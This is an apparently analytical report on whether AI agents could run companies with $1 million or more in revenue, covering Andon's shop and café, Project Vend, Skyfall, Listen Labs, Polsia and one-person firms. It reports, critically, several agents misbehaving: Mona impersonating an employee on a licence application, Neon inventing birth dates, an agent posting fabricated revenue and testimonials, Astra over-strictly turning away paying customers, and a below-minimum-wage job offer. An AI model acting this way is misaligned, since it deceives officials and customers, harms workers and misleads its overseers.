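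Luna's revenue estimate is $200 to $260 a day, so sales would have to roughly quadruple to reach $960. At $25 per purchase, that would take 39 purchases a day, or about five an hour. When IEEE Spectrum interviewed a clerk about an hour into his shift, two people had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

bzh.life reports that Luna put the break-even point at only about $500 a day. That is close to its estimate of monthly costs divided by 30, and rent and one clerk's wages account for nearly all of those costs. So Luna seems to have left out most of the cost of the goods. If so, the shop's manager has been aiming at about half the sales it needs, which is a more serious mistake than the candles.

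The most uncertain figure in the table is the cost of AI. The SFGate reporter wrote that revenue lagged far behind it, which would mean that Luna's computing costs more than $6,000 a month. That seems very high, since the best model on Vending-Bench 2 cost $810 for a whole simulated year, though Luna also speaks to customers. It is also hard to reconcile with the shop's balance. Rent and one clerk's wages for five months come to about $65,000, and sales probably brought in about $35,000. The difference explains $30,000 of the $40,000 decline, leaving only about $10,000 for stock and AI. Either the reporter was mistaken or Andon pays for the computing separately.

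Even at break-even, the shop would sell only about $350,000 worth of goods a year. It would take three such shops to reach $1 million and nearly thirty to reach $10 million.

### Andon Café

Andon's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026. The agent in charge, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) explains. Mona hired two baristas and instructs them over Slack.

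Observer reports that the café's first-week sales were 10,000 kronor (about $1,068). Daily Sabah reports total sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. If that total covers about three weeks, the café took in about $270 a day, slightly more than the San Francisco shop and equivalent to just under $100,000 a year. *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, from Nova News, reports 50 to 80 customers a day, so each spent an average of about $3.40 to $5.40, roughly the price of a coffee. Many came out of curiosity, which may not last.

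Mona's mistakes mostly came from wrong assumptions about what a kitchen can do. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. After fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed these orders on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of the orders.

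One barista told the news agency AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself, according to Nova News. Observer reports that Mona impersonated an Andon employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it expected officials to give a person priority.

*AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says both that the café had led to violations of labour rights and that no direct harm had occurred. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated, so it adds little to the barista's account.

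### What people still did

None of these trials meets the strict reading, because people worked in every business. Some come close to the middle reading, which allows people to do physical work.

| Trial | What people did | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Restocked the fridge, posed as the wholesaler, corrected false claims | Middle at best |
| Project Vend, second phase | Restocked the machines, checked every purchase, reversed a takeover of the chief executive's job | Loose |
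| Wall Street Journal | Received, shelved and recorded the stock | Middle at best |
| Andon Market | Chose the site, served customers, handled personnel matters | Middle for stock and prices, loose for staff |
| Andon Café | Made and served the coffee, caught bad orders, stood ready to overrule Mona on pay | Middle, if Andon never overruled it |

The second phase of Project Vend is the only trial in the table with a reported profit, but it meets only the loose reading. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no means of paying, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. That check may have made little difference if the person approved everything, but people intervened elsewhere. Claudius and Cash were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as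 a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee talked it into announcing that a colleague had been elected chief executive, the project's staff had to put Cash back in the job. Without people, the business would have lost more money and possibly broken the law.

Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, says its businesses have no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). That seems too strong for the shop, where bzh.life reports that Andon's staff deal with personnel questions, such as what to pay a worker whose shift Luna has cancelled. SFGate's reporter went further, writing that people have to rubber-stamp every decision Luna makes. The founders have also written that they monitor every interaction. Reading records afterwards is different from approving decisions beforehand, but published accounts don't show how often the monitoring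 leads staff to do the latter.

The workers also make more of the decisions than their job titles suggest. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to look for something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

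### Bad management or a bad business

Andon's losses could mean that AI agents are poor managers, or that a small gift shop with a rent of $7,500 a month would lose money under almost any manager. The French article attributes the early losses at the shop and the café to rent and wages, and says things improved as newer models came out.

On the assumptions above, the shop would lose money even if it paid no rent. Monthly sales of $7,000 would leave $3,500 after paying for the goods, which is less than the clerk's wages.

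The mistakes that made the news don't explain much either. If the shop was closed for five days and would have taken $230 a day, the closure cost it about $600 after the cost of goods. The toilet-seat covers can't have cost much. A far bigger problem is that very few people buy anything, and much of that is probably due to Luna's choice of goods. The reporters from SFGate and SFist both thought the selection made no sense.

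Some of the blame belongs to the founders, though. They decided against price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, according to the Shop! Association, a retail trade body. To buy a soda, the SFGate reporter had to pick up a telephone and correct Luna when it heard "Olipop" as "lollipop". A clerk who could have made the sale was standing at the counter. Some customers presumably give up. But the shop has also had publicity that no ordinary gift shop could afford, including the front page of the New York Times. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon. If that is right, the losses may be a reasonable advertising expense.

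Luna acknowledged the publicity in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website 13 days after the shop opened. Luna wrote that novelty brings people in once and that the shop would fail quickly if it weren't also good at business. By then Luna had arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment, paying the artists only after a sale, which is a sensible way to stock a shop before it's clear what customers want.

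The best way to separate the two explanations would be to give a human manager the same shop, budget and rules. Andon could alternate between Luna and a person every two months for a year, or rent six similar shops and assign managers at random. It would have to compare sales after the cost of goods, and either keep the telephone for both managers or remove it. Small differences would be hard to detect in one shop, where a few good weekends can change a month's result, but it would soon be obvious if a competent person could sell four times as much. Andon plans to try new models in the same shop, which is cheaper but less informative, because the seasons change and the novelty wears off between models.

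A fair comparison would also include the manager's pay. If a human manager cost $6,000 a month and Andon paid for Luna's computing either way, the manager would have to raise monthly sales from $7,000 to $19,000 just to keep the shop's losses the same as they are with Luna. So Luna could be a much worse shopkeeper than a person and still be the cheaper choice, though the shop could lose money under either.

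The shop's losses are weak evidence that AI can't run a profitable company, because Luna didn't choose the business. An experienced retailer might have refused the lease because of the rent. An autonomous company in 2027 could do without a lease or a clerk by selling software or having another firm ship its goods. Luna's choice of stock is more worrying for Clark's prediction, because an online business also has to work out what people want, and it won't get sales from curious tourists walking past.

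### Pion

On 14 September 2026 Andon opened the system behind its businesses to outsiders under the name Pion. Andon describes Pion as an agent that can run any company fully autonomously. According to the company's description, quoted by Slashdot, the agents' tools include email, a phone, banking, a web browser and secure computers for running programs. The agents keep working on the business after a conversation ends.

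In June, before the public launch, Fortune described how Andon's businesses were organised. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and agents below it handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. This resembles the arrangement with Seymour Cash and may have the same weakness if all the agents run on one model.

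Andon has used Pion for its vending machines, the shop, the café and some radio stations. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* mentions radio among the jobs Andon uses to test models, but there seem to be no public sales figures for the stations. Andon wrote in its launch announcement that "Setup is trivial, the agents do the rest", which seems inconsistent with how much the shop's clerks and owners still do.

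Pion could matter to Clark's prediction mainly by increasing the number of attempts. Someone with an idea for a business no longer has to write a harness, and outside users can avoid paying rent. But access is limited to a research preview with a waiting list. The businesses would also share a harness, so a flaw in Pion could cause many of them to fail at once. According to the French article, Andon acknowledges that uncontrolled autonomous companies are risky and says that automated monitoring is its top priority.

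As of early December 2026, no outside user seems to have published the accounts of a business run on Pion. The nearest thing is Andon's own Make Me a Million-Bench, whose businesses lost money even though they paid no shop rent. Most of them had no customers, which is much the same problem Luna had.

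## Commercial businesses run by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, Skyfall AI, the company behind the amusement-park simulation, got around the problem of finding customers by buying three small digital businesses that already had some. It put a network of AI agents called Steve-001 in charge of their daily work. Other ventures started from scratch, and one sells AI-run companies to the public.

### Skyfall's three businesses

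Two of Skyfall's three founders, Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, had earlier started Maluuba, a deep-learning laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026 they planned to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and double its revenue in six months, Gizmodo reported. According to NextView, a Skyfall investor, people would sign legal papers, set up the first systems and file taxes, and AI would do everything else, including pricing. This arrangement would have met the middle reading of the prediction.

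The system that Skyfall launched on 9 November meets only the loose one, because a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Skyfall AI nevertheless announced that it was running the businesses "autonomously". By its account, Steve works roughly like this:

1. Steve maintains a program that represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another.
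2. It simulates possible actions with this program and proposes one, sometimes with a forecast and a level of confidence.
3. A "policy engine" compares the proposal with the owner's rules on spending, customers and types of decision. It then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it.
4. Specialist agents, such as a growth agent and an engineering agent, do the work.
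5. Steve compares the result with the forecast and may change its plan, its instructions or its own code.

An owner could, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. If the owner removed all approval requirements and stopped setting the direction, the same software could meet the middle reading. Skyfall hasn't said how often Steve asks for approval.

Dividing the work among agents caused a problem that a single agent wouldn't have. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a website update that the growth agent assigned to the engineering agent, which sent it straight back. They kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when agents disagree. It's encouraging that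 the system repaired itself, but nobody has reported how long the loop lasted, and even a few hours' delay would matter much more for a broken checkout page than for a routine update.

The first results were mixed. Monthly revenue at one business had grown by 127.7% over a quarter, but Skyfall said only that it had been running the business on Steve for more than two months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Revenue at the second was still 3% below its level at purchase. That may be better than it looks, because the business had been shrinking for five years and is now winning new customers. The third had been on Steve for only a week.

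Skyfall has published no revenue in dollars, so growth of 127.7% could mean a rise from $1,000 a month to $2,277, or from $100,000 to $227,700. The first business is almost certainly below the threshold of $10 million a year in Clark's own text. To be making that much now, it would have needed about $366,000 a month, or $4.4 million a year, before the growth began, and hardly anyone would sell such a business for the planned price of $1 million.

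It is harder to rule out that the business met the $1 million threshold from the press reports. It would have needed revenue of about $36,600 a month before the growth, or $439,000 a year, and a small software company with that revenue might well sell for $1 million. But Skyfall probably paid much less, since it has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups, an average of $400,000 each.

If the first business kept growing at the same pace for another four quarters, its revenue would multiply by about 27. It would need revenue of $31,000 a month today to reach $833,000 a month, or $10 million annualised, by November 2027. Its growth is very unlikely to continue at that pace, because a small business can double its revenue with a price rise or a few dozen new customers but soon runs out of these easy gains.

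Skyfall also promised public dashboards that show each agent's work and decisions. These could be close to the log an outsider would need to judge autonomy. However, the dashboards hide the businesses' names, so outsiders can't confirm the claimed growth with customers or check whether the businesses have human staff.

### What buying a business changes

A purchased business comes with customers, revenue and suppliers, as PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* points out. Skyfall's test therefore leaves out getting a business started, the step that was hardest for Luna and most of Andon's online businesses. It is still a useful test of management, and more realistic than Vending-Bench because the customers are real and can cancel.

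It's also hard to tell how much of the growth is due to AI. Owners often neglect small software products before selling them, and a competent new owner can raise old prices, repair the sign-up page and start advertising. To measure Steve's contribution, Skyfall would need to compare it with a person who took over a similar business with the same budget. Skyfall would also have to publish costs. If a business raised its monthly revenue from $10,000 to $22,770 by spending an extra $15,000 a month on advertising, it would be worse off.

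Buying a company could still be the quickest way to reach the revenue figure. Pasupalak told Forbes that Skyfall might try to automate businesses valued at tens of millions of dollars, perhaps next year, according to HotNews.ro's *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere*. A software company bought for $30 million, at three times its yearly revenue, would already bring in $10 million a year. But a company that Skyfall buys in 2027 can't complete a year under the agents' management by November, so people would deserve most of the credit for its sales.

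Other investors have the same idea. Y Combinator's *Rocketable* describes a company that buys software products and replaces their teams with agents, but it gives no revenue figures either. The company's founders concede that agents aren't yet intelligent enough for some functions.

### Listen's styling app

Listen Labs sells software that interviews people for market research. In July 2026 it published an experiment in which an intern told an agent to use the company's interviews to create a viral app. The intern required the app to use new image models but didn't give the agent a product idea, so the agent had to work out what people wanted, which Luna did badly.

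Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes how the agent first interviewed 200 people about everyday frustrations and found about ten recurring ones. It developed ten product ideas for each frustration and tested all 100 on potential customers. People found debt and unemployment painful but doubted that an app could solve them. The agent settled on personal appearance and built LooksMax, which scored people's looks from a photo.

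The product's name put off 72% of test users, 78% called its score actively harmful, and 75% hesitated or refused to pay the $1 fee. The agent replaced the product with StyleFits, which suggests outfits, haircuts and colours. When people compared the price with free advice from ChatGPT, the agent cut the price of eight reports from $5 to $3 and made the first report free. It also added links to the clothes, which 54% of users had asked for. In all, the agent ran about 2,000 interviews over two weeks.

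StyleFits then attracted more than 400 paying users, mostly or entirely through advertisements on Meta's platforms. It spent $2,000 on the advertisements, or nearly $5 per customer, and brought in $1,293, or about $3.20 per customer. That is roughly the price of one set of reports, so few customers seem to have bought a second.

The full loss was larger. The agent used more than 163 million tokens, which would cost about $800 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The biggest expense was probably the interviews, which would have cost $10,000 if Listen had paid each participant $5. That is nearly eight times the app's revenue. An ordinary founder couldn't afford that much research for a $3 product, but Listen could treat it as marketing for its own software.

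Clark's prediction sets no limit on losses, so StyleFits could in principle satisfy it while losing money. At the same ratio of advertising to sales, it would need about $1.55 million in advertising to bring in $1 million in revenue, and $15.5 million to bring in $10 million. A rich backer could pay for that, but the advertisements would probably become less effective as spending grew, because the keenest customers tend to buy first.

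Listen's staff still had to carry out some tasks that the agent couldn't do itself and wrote down for them. They provided a selfie and identity document to open the advertising account, and pasted in the keys for the payment system and database. None of these tasks seems to have involved a business decision, so the experiment comes close to the middle reading.

Like Luna, the agent forgot things it had learned. An early study had hinted that people wouldn't pay until they trusted the product, but the agent didn't apply this when it built LooksMax. It added a sign of trustworthiness only after rediscovering this several studies later. Listen thinks a human researcher would have carried the finding forward.

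### Businesses started from nothing

In Andon's more recent test, Make Me a Million-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Pion with $1,000 apiece. The test lasted only 77 hours from 30 November (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), so the losses are much less surprising than they would be after a few months.

The 15 businesses took in $825.91, or about $94,000 a year at that pace. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. Four customers paid a total of $316 for reports that builders need for energy permits, and two paid a total of $338 for funeral programmes. Both products are dull, but they meet an urgent need for a clear group of buyers, and are probably a better choice than another styling app.

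All 12 customers came through Google ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while a business run by people typically manages about 4%. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, against costs of roughly $1,710. Fable's five businesses would then have nearly broken even, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil and ignoring the cost of computing, which Andon left out. A newer model or a better website might be able to raise the purchase rate to 4%.

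GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least money, although it sold nothing. It spent little on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. The rules forbade human help, but Faisal reports that Astra asked for it 21 times. Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that Astra and Fable passed to a person. It looked more autonomous partly because it was willing to lie. It invented birth dates to complete two sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

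A smaller experiment, Running Unattended, gave an agent called Tally $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. The owner set up the accounts, gave Tally a prepaid card and then left it to work alone. The test is nearly the same as the one in Manifold's question about an AI that earns more than $10,000 from at most $100. Of these businesses, Tally's comes closest to meeting the strict reading, provided that the owner does not intervene.

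Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* shows that Tally had no revenue and had spent none of its $100 by the end of day 2. Two days is too short to judge the outcome, but the goal looks hard to reach. Tally's only product was a $39 guide to running a business like its own, so it needed 257 sales to reach its goal, or 4.4 a day over the remaining 58 days. The site had 24 visitors on day 2, and at that level of traffic more than 18% of visitors would have to buy. Tally decided not to change its plan yet, although it had found another AI-run business that sold similar guides and still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

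Businesses run by AI agents often sell advice about such businesses. Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026) describes a venture whose first product is a free guide to how agents work. Three agents worked on the project, and a human founder approved anything that would be hard to undo. On 15 October the venture had no revenue, no sign-ups and nothing for sale.

Its original website instead listed 847 members, $4,720 in monthly revenue and testimonials from three people who didn't exist. An agent had written these as placeholders, and they went live before anyone checked them. The founder's project has since removed them and admitted the mistake. Anyone who judged the venture by that website would have recorded a small success, which is a good reason to ask for payment records before believing any AI-run company's revenue figures.

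### Polsia and the companies on it

Polsia is the only venture here known to have reported more than $1 million in revenue. It sells a service that builds and runs companies. A customer describes an idea, or presses a "Surprise Me" button to get one, and AI agents build a website, write code, answer customers and run advertisements. Every night the agents choose and carry out the next tasks, then email the customer a report. Polsia's founder, Ben Broca, who also uses the name Ben Cera, is its only employee.

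In March 2026 Broca reported annualised revenue of $4.5 million for Polsia (Garfinkle, 2026, *The one-person unicorn*). By May the figure was nearly $10 million, and Polsia had raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million. If these figures are accurate, Polsia had almost reached Clark's threshold a year and a half before his deadline.

The first problem is how Polsia calculates its annualised figure. *Polsia solo founder with no employees raises $30M at $250M valuation* (Griffin, 2026) includes a breakdown by critics that attributes about $4.6 million of the figure to subscriptions, $2 million to one-off tasks and $2 million to customers' spending on advertising. The subscription amount is consistent with Polsia's roughly 7,600 customers paying $49 a month, or about $4.5 million a year.

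Most of the advertising money goes to Meta. Griffin reports that Polsia keeps 20% of it, but henrythe9th writes in *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI* that Polsia passes it on at cost. By either account, Polsia's own annualised revenue in May was closer to $8 million than $10 million.

In *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, Broca told Warner that about half of new customers cancel in the first month, and that many people sign up just to look around. This makes annualised revenue a poor guide to a year's sales. A thousand new subscribers at $49 a month add $588,000 to annualised revenue, but if half leave after one month and the rest stay all year, they pay $318,500. Polsia's agent gave henrythe9th a higher retention figure of 85% in the second month. That figure may count only people who had stayed past the first month.

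CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, projects that Polsia could still reach about $10 million in full-year revenue by the end of 2026. Polsia originally used Anthropic's Claude, but CzechCrunch adds that Broca lost money on many customers' accounts for a long time and eventually moved to free Chinese models.

The second and more serious problem for Clark's prediction is that Broca runs the company. He decides its strategy, designs features in long conversations with AI models and checks important changes to billing. An outside law firm and an infrastructure company also work for him. Critics claim that people also review and score the agents' work. Broca estimates that agents do about 80% of the work and wants to reach 100%. For now, Polsia meets only the loose reading of the prediction.

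Polsia's revenue comes from people who hope to own a successful AI-run company, so it doesn't show that such companies succeed. Polsia also takes 20% of its customers' revenue, which allows a rough estimate of how much their companies bring in. After subscriptions, tasks and advertising, at most about $1.4 million of Polsia's annualised revenue is left. If all of that came from the 20% share, the companies' combined revenue would be $7 million a year, or about $920 for each of the 7,600 customers. The true average is probably much lower. Even $920 would leave a customer only about $150 after Polsia's share and the $588 annual subscription, before any spending on advertising.

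henrythe9th's interview seems to contradict this, because Polsia's agent described an annualised $6.3 million as revenue flowing through the customers' companies. But the same article also treats that figure as Polsia's own revenue, and it falls neatly between the $4.5 million of March and the nearly $10 million of May. The agent probably described it wrongly. It had also nearly invented a calendar link while arranging a meeting with a partner.

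One or two companies could be earning far more than the average. However, a customer with $1 million in sales would be Polsia's best advertisement, and Broca didn't name one when Warner told him that few customers were making much money. He replied that fewer than 10% of shops on Shopify, the online-shop platform, are profitable, and that Polsia had launched only a few months earlier.

Polsia's results give some evidence on the argument that enough attempts will produce a success. Critics count about 120,000 projects on Polsia, of which some 8,500 were active. If none reached $1 million, the chance per project is probably below about 1 in 40,000, or below 1 in 2,800 if only the active ones count as real attempts. These figures use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit at 95% confidence when *n* independent attempts produce no successes. They apply to casual attempts, a few months old, that all share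 one harness. A serious founder with a newer model could have far better odds. But a large number of AI-run companies is clearly not enough by itself, since most of these projects belonged to Polsia's customers and had hardly any customers of their own.

More platforms of this kind are appearing. The makers of Locus Founder announced it on Y Combinator's site for a June launch. It builds an online business from a text message, finds products for the business to sell and posts its advertisements. The customer is supposed to "drive the whole thing" by text, so these businesses too would meet only the loose reading unless the customer stopped texting.

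### OpenClaw, Paperclip and crypto agents

People can also assemble an AI-run company from free software. OpenClaw is an open-source agent. Paperclip, which appeared in March 2026, organises OpenClaw and other agents into a company with job titles, goals and budgets. The agents start work on a schedule or when they receive a task, then report to the agent above them. By October, more than 105,000 users had bookmarked Paperclip on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Paperclip AI Review 2026* (Ganglani, 2026).

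Much of Paperclip's software exists to keep a person in control, although its tutorials advertise a "zero-human company". It includes approval stages, spending limits and a record of what every agent did. Users "verify the output", according to Paperclip's own description. Owners can leave out many of these checks, and some presumably do. Ganglani reports no revenue for any business run this way, and there seems to be no well-documented case of one earning $1 million. Bookmarks are also a poor measure of how many people have tried, because bookmarking a project takes far less time than building a business.

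Claims about large numbers of autonomous agents deserve similar caution. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, supposedly had up to 1.5 million of them, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the vast majority, or one person for every 88 agents (Oreskovic, Fortune, 2026). If one person sets up 88 similar shops, they are much closer to one attempt at a business than to 88 separate attempts.

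Crypto agents have been linked to larger sums, but mostly not to revenue. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a token it promoted rose so much that its holdings were worth millions of dollars on paper. The bitcoin was a gift and the rest was a gain on an asset, so neither counts as revenue.

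### The cases by revenue

By early December 2026, no business that meets the middle reading seems to have publicly reported $1 million in yearly sales, though some may have reached it without publicity. Warner's doctor mentioned having a side business led by Claude, and the owner of a profitable automated shop has a reason to keep quiet, since competitors could copy it with the same models. But founders who want investment have a reason to publicize their sales, and AI-run companies attract a lot of press, so a business with yearly sales near $10 million would probably be publicly known.

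In the table, the Polsia average is the upper estimate calculated above. Skyfall has published no sales figures, so its position is a guess.

| Business | Revenue | Costs or result | Source of the figures | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polsia itself | Nearly $10 million annualised in May 2026, about $8 million without advertising money | Lost money on many accounts | Founder and critics | Loose |
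| Skyfall's three businesses | Unknown, probably below $1 million a year each | Unknown | Skyfall AI | Loose |
| StyleFits | $1,293 in total | $2,000 on advertising, plus interviews and computing | Listen Labs | Middle |
| Average company on Polsia | At most about $920 a year | $588 a year for the subscription | Estimate from critics' breakdown | Loose in most cases |
| Andon's 15 online businesses | $826 in 77 hours, all together | Lost $2,742 before computing | Andon Labs | Middle at best |
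| Running Unattended | $0 by day 2 of 60 | Nothing spent from its $100 | Its AI operator | Strict, if the owner stays out |
| Rogue Agents | $0 by 15 October 2026 | Unknown | Its AI spokesman | Loose |

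## Revenue of one-person and very small firms

Clark also predicted that multiple "human & AI companies" would have revenue of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars by November 2027. Anthropic already met that description, so this is a forecast only if it means companies with very few people. Such companies are also relevant to his prediction about autonomous companies, because a firm with two people and huge sales already runs with almost no people, and an agent would have to take over whatever those two still do.

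Clark didn't limit how many people such a company could employ, but a limit of ten seems reasonable. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Y Combinator has invited applications from start-ups that could reach $50 million to $100 million in revenue with no more than ten people.

### Medvi and its partners

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is the best documented case. Some people counted it as the first one-person billion-dollar company. Matthew Gallagher started it with $20,000 and had 300 customers in the first month, according to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business*. In 2025 it had $401 million in sales, 250,000 customers and a net profit margin of 16.2%, according to New York Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*. Hims & Hers, a larger competitor, had $2.4 billion in revenue, 2,442 employees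 and a margin of 5.5%. Medvi had two employees, and would have had about 410 at Hims & Hers's ratio of employees to revenue.

According to eWeek, Medvi is a middleman, and existing telehealth platforms provide the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. Medvi's profit margin implies costs of about $336 million in 2025. Two people's pay would account for little of that, so most of it presumably went to these platforms and to advertising.

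Some of Medvi's sales also come through affiliates, marketers who send it customers for a commission. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration warned Medvi about misleading claims on a Medvi-branded website. Gallagher replied that the site belonged to an affiliate, according to Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*. Futurism had also found AI-generated pictures of patients on Medvi's own website, along with the name of a medical practitioner who said he had nothing to do with the company. Some of Medvi's revenue may therefore have depended on dishonest advertising, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

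Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* advises scepticism about the whole story. At the least, the $401 million is a better figure to use than the $1.8 billion projected for 2026. That projection dates from April, and no published sales figures seem to have confirmed it since.

Relying on partners makes Medvi less impressive as a two-person company, but it could still be an autonomous one. The partners' doctors and pharmacists don't count against Medvi, just as a printing firm's staff don't count against an AI-run poster shop. If an agent took over everything that Gallagher and his brother do, Medvi would meet even the strict reading of Clark's prediction, with revenue 40 times the $10 million in his text.

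Little is public about how the brothers spend their time, but the known examples suggest they catch the software's mistakes. Medvi's customer-service chatbot invented drug prices and offered products Medvi didn't sell. When a small website update broke the checkout, Gallagher ran home from a hike and fixed it.

### Smaller cases

No other company with so few people seems to have published sales close to Medvi's. TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards and quizzes, was earning about $1 million a month with 13 employees in March, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $920,000 a year per employee, slightly less than at Hims & Hers. The comparison favors Hims & Hers, because part of its revenue goes to buying the drugs it sells. Even so, TurboAI shows that a small, fast-growing AI company doesn't necessarily have unusual revenue per person.

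Mint reports that Butternut AI, which makes a website builder, went from nine people to four after its founders decided that agents could replace five engineers. It has about 10,000 paying customers, but the founders gave no revenue figure.

In a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, Helena Gagern, who runs a venture capital fund in San Francisco, described a start-up with no employees that has a drug in animal testing. AI agents drove the choice of disease, the research and the design of the trial. The company still has a founder, and people presumably care for the animals. Gagern didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check how much the founder decides. It is probably years from selling anything. Gagern also said that some companies have made tens of millions of dollars in their first year without venture capital, but she didn't name them or give their staff numbers.

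In the other example, two founders in Helsinki built two automated biology laboratories and then told an agent to build a third. The agent manages a budget of roughly $500,000, buys the instruments and instructs the contractors. This fits the middle reading, and the budget is five times what Luna had for its shop in San Francisco. But the agent is spending the founders' money and using lessons from their first two laboratories. Spending a budget sensibly is a useful skill for running a company, but it is much easier when the founders have already decided what to build.

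Hiring may also make sense again above a certain size. Yuri Ammosov, a researcher at a Moscow university, told Kommersant that one-person services grow until revenue reaches about 10 million roubles a year ($125,000 at 80 roubles to the dollar), after which people become cheaper than AI. The article doesn't include his calculation. Medvi and Polsia both have revenue far above that level, though both buy a lot of help from other firms.

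### How many people are trying

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than seven million one-person companies had started in China in 2025, about 42% more than the year before. The figure comes from Chinese state media, according to VietNamNet's *Hơn 7 triệu startup một người mọc lên tại Trung Quốc*, and covers many kinds of business besides AI start-ups. The Chongqing news site Hualong puts it at 7.315 million, up 42.3%. Kommersant mistook these new registrations for the total number of one-person companies in China, which is much larger.

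People's Daily's *AI drives boom in one-person companies nationwide* attributes the total to a report by the Zhongguancun Talent Association, which counted more than 16 million one-person companies in June 2025, or 27.4% of all Chinese enterprises. UDN's *AI效應 陸一人公司崛起…至2025年底衝上1,600萬家* cites the same report for the same number but dates it to the end of 2025. According to China Daily's *One-person companies rise in popularity, gain policy support* (2026), 2.86 million of these companies registered in the first half of 2025. If the full-year figure is also right, 4.46 million registered in the second half, 56% more than in the first. That is possible, but the two counts may use different definitions.

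None of these figures shows how many people run a business alone with AI. Chinese law defines a one-person company as one with a single shareholder, as the state news agency Xinhua points out, so it can have hundreds of employees and use no AI. A new company law that took effect in July 2024 also ended the rule that one person could own only one such company. Part of the growth in 2025 may come from people registering a second or third.

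Weekly applications to form a business in the United States never averaged 80,000 in the 15 years to 2019, but have almost always exceeded 100,000 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to an analysis by the asset manager Apollo reported in The Irish Times. The data presumably come from the Census Bureau's weekly series. The comparison leaves out 2020 to late 2022, and applications had already jumped in 2020, during the pandemic, so ChatGPT can't have started the rise. Many applications never lead to a working business.

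The data company Beauhurst and the bank NatWest counted 28,100 application-software companies in the UK's official company register that were formed in the first half of 2026, 40% more than a year earlier. AI coding tools are a plausible cause, since they make software cheaper to build. But the register doesn't show how many of these companies are one-person firms or how many have customers.

New firms were getting smaller long before AI agents. J.P. Eggers of New York University told Fortune (2026) that companies less than a year old had seven to nine people 15 or 20 years ago, and three or four by about 2023. They shrank partly because they could outsource marketing, legal work and design to contractors, and Medvi outsources much more.

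### What most of them earn

The best revenue figures come from Honghub, a business incubator in Hangzhou for one-person companies. More than half of the about 1,500 companies it surveyed had revenue below $1,000 a month, according to VietNamNet. IANS's *Unemployed Chinese youth launching solo AI startups in a brutal market* says the companies were "earning" under $1,000, which could mean profit, but VietNamNet's wording clearly refers to sales. More than half therefore have annual revenue below $12,000, and would have to increase it at least 83-fold to reach $1 million.

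Honghub (2026) left this finding out of its press release about the survey and instead emphasised how much cheaper AI is than developers. The release mentions that many founders were still at the side-project or early full-time stage, so some probably didn't expect much revenue yet. It concludes that founders can now build plenty of products but can't find enough customers. One of the founders in VietNamNet's article has spent two years on a sleep and meditation app that has about 1,000 users, about 35 of whom pay.

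Press profiles give a very different impression because they cover the successes and leave out the failures, which is known as survivorship bias. Zhang Jinhui, whom Xinhua profiled, expects her AI-made short dramas to bring in more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in 2026. Her company is one of 51 projects that Honghub has accepted from more than 2,500 applications, and it is presumably among the most successful of the 51.

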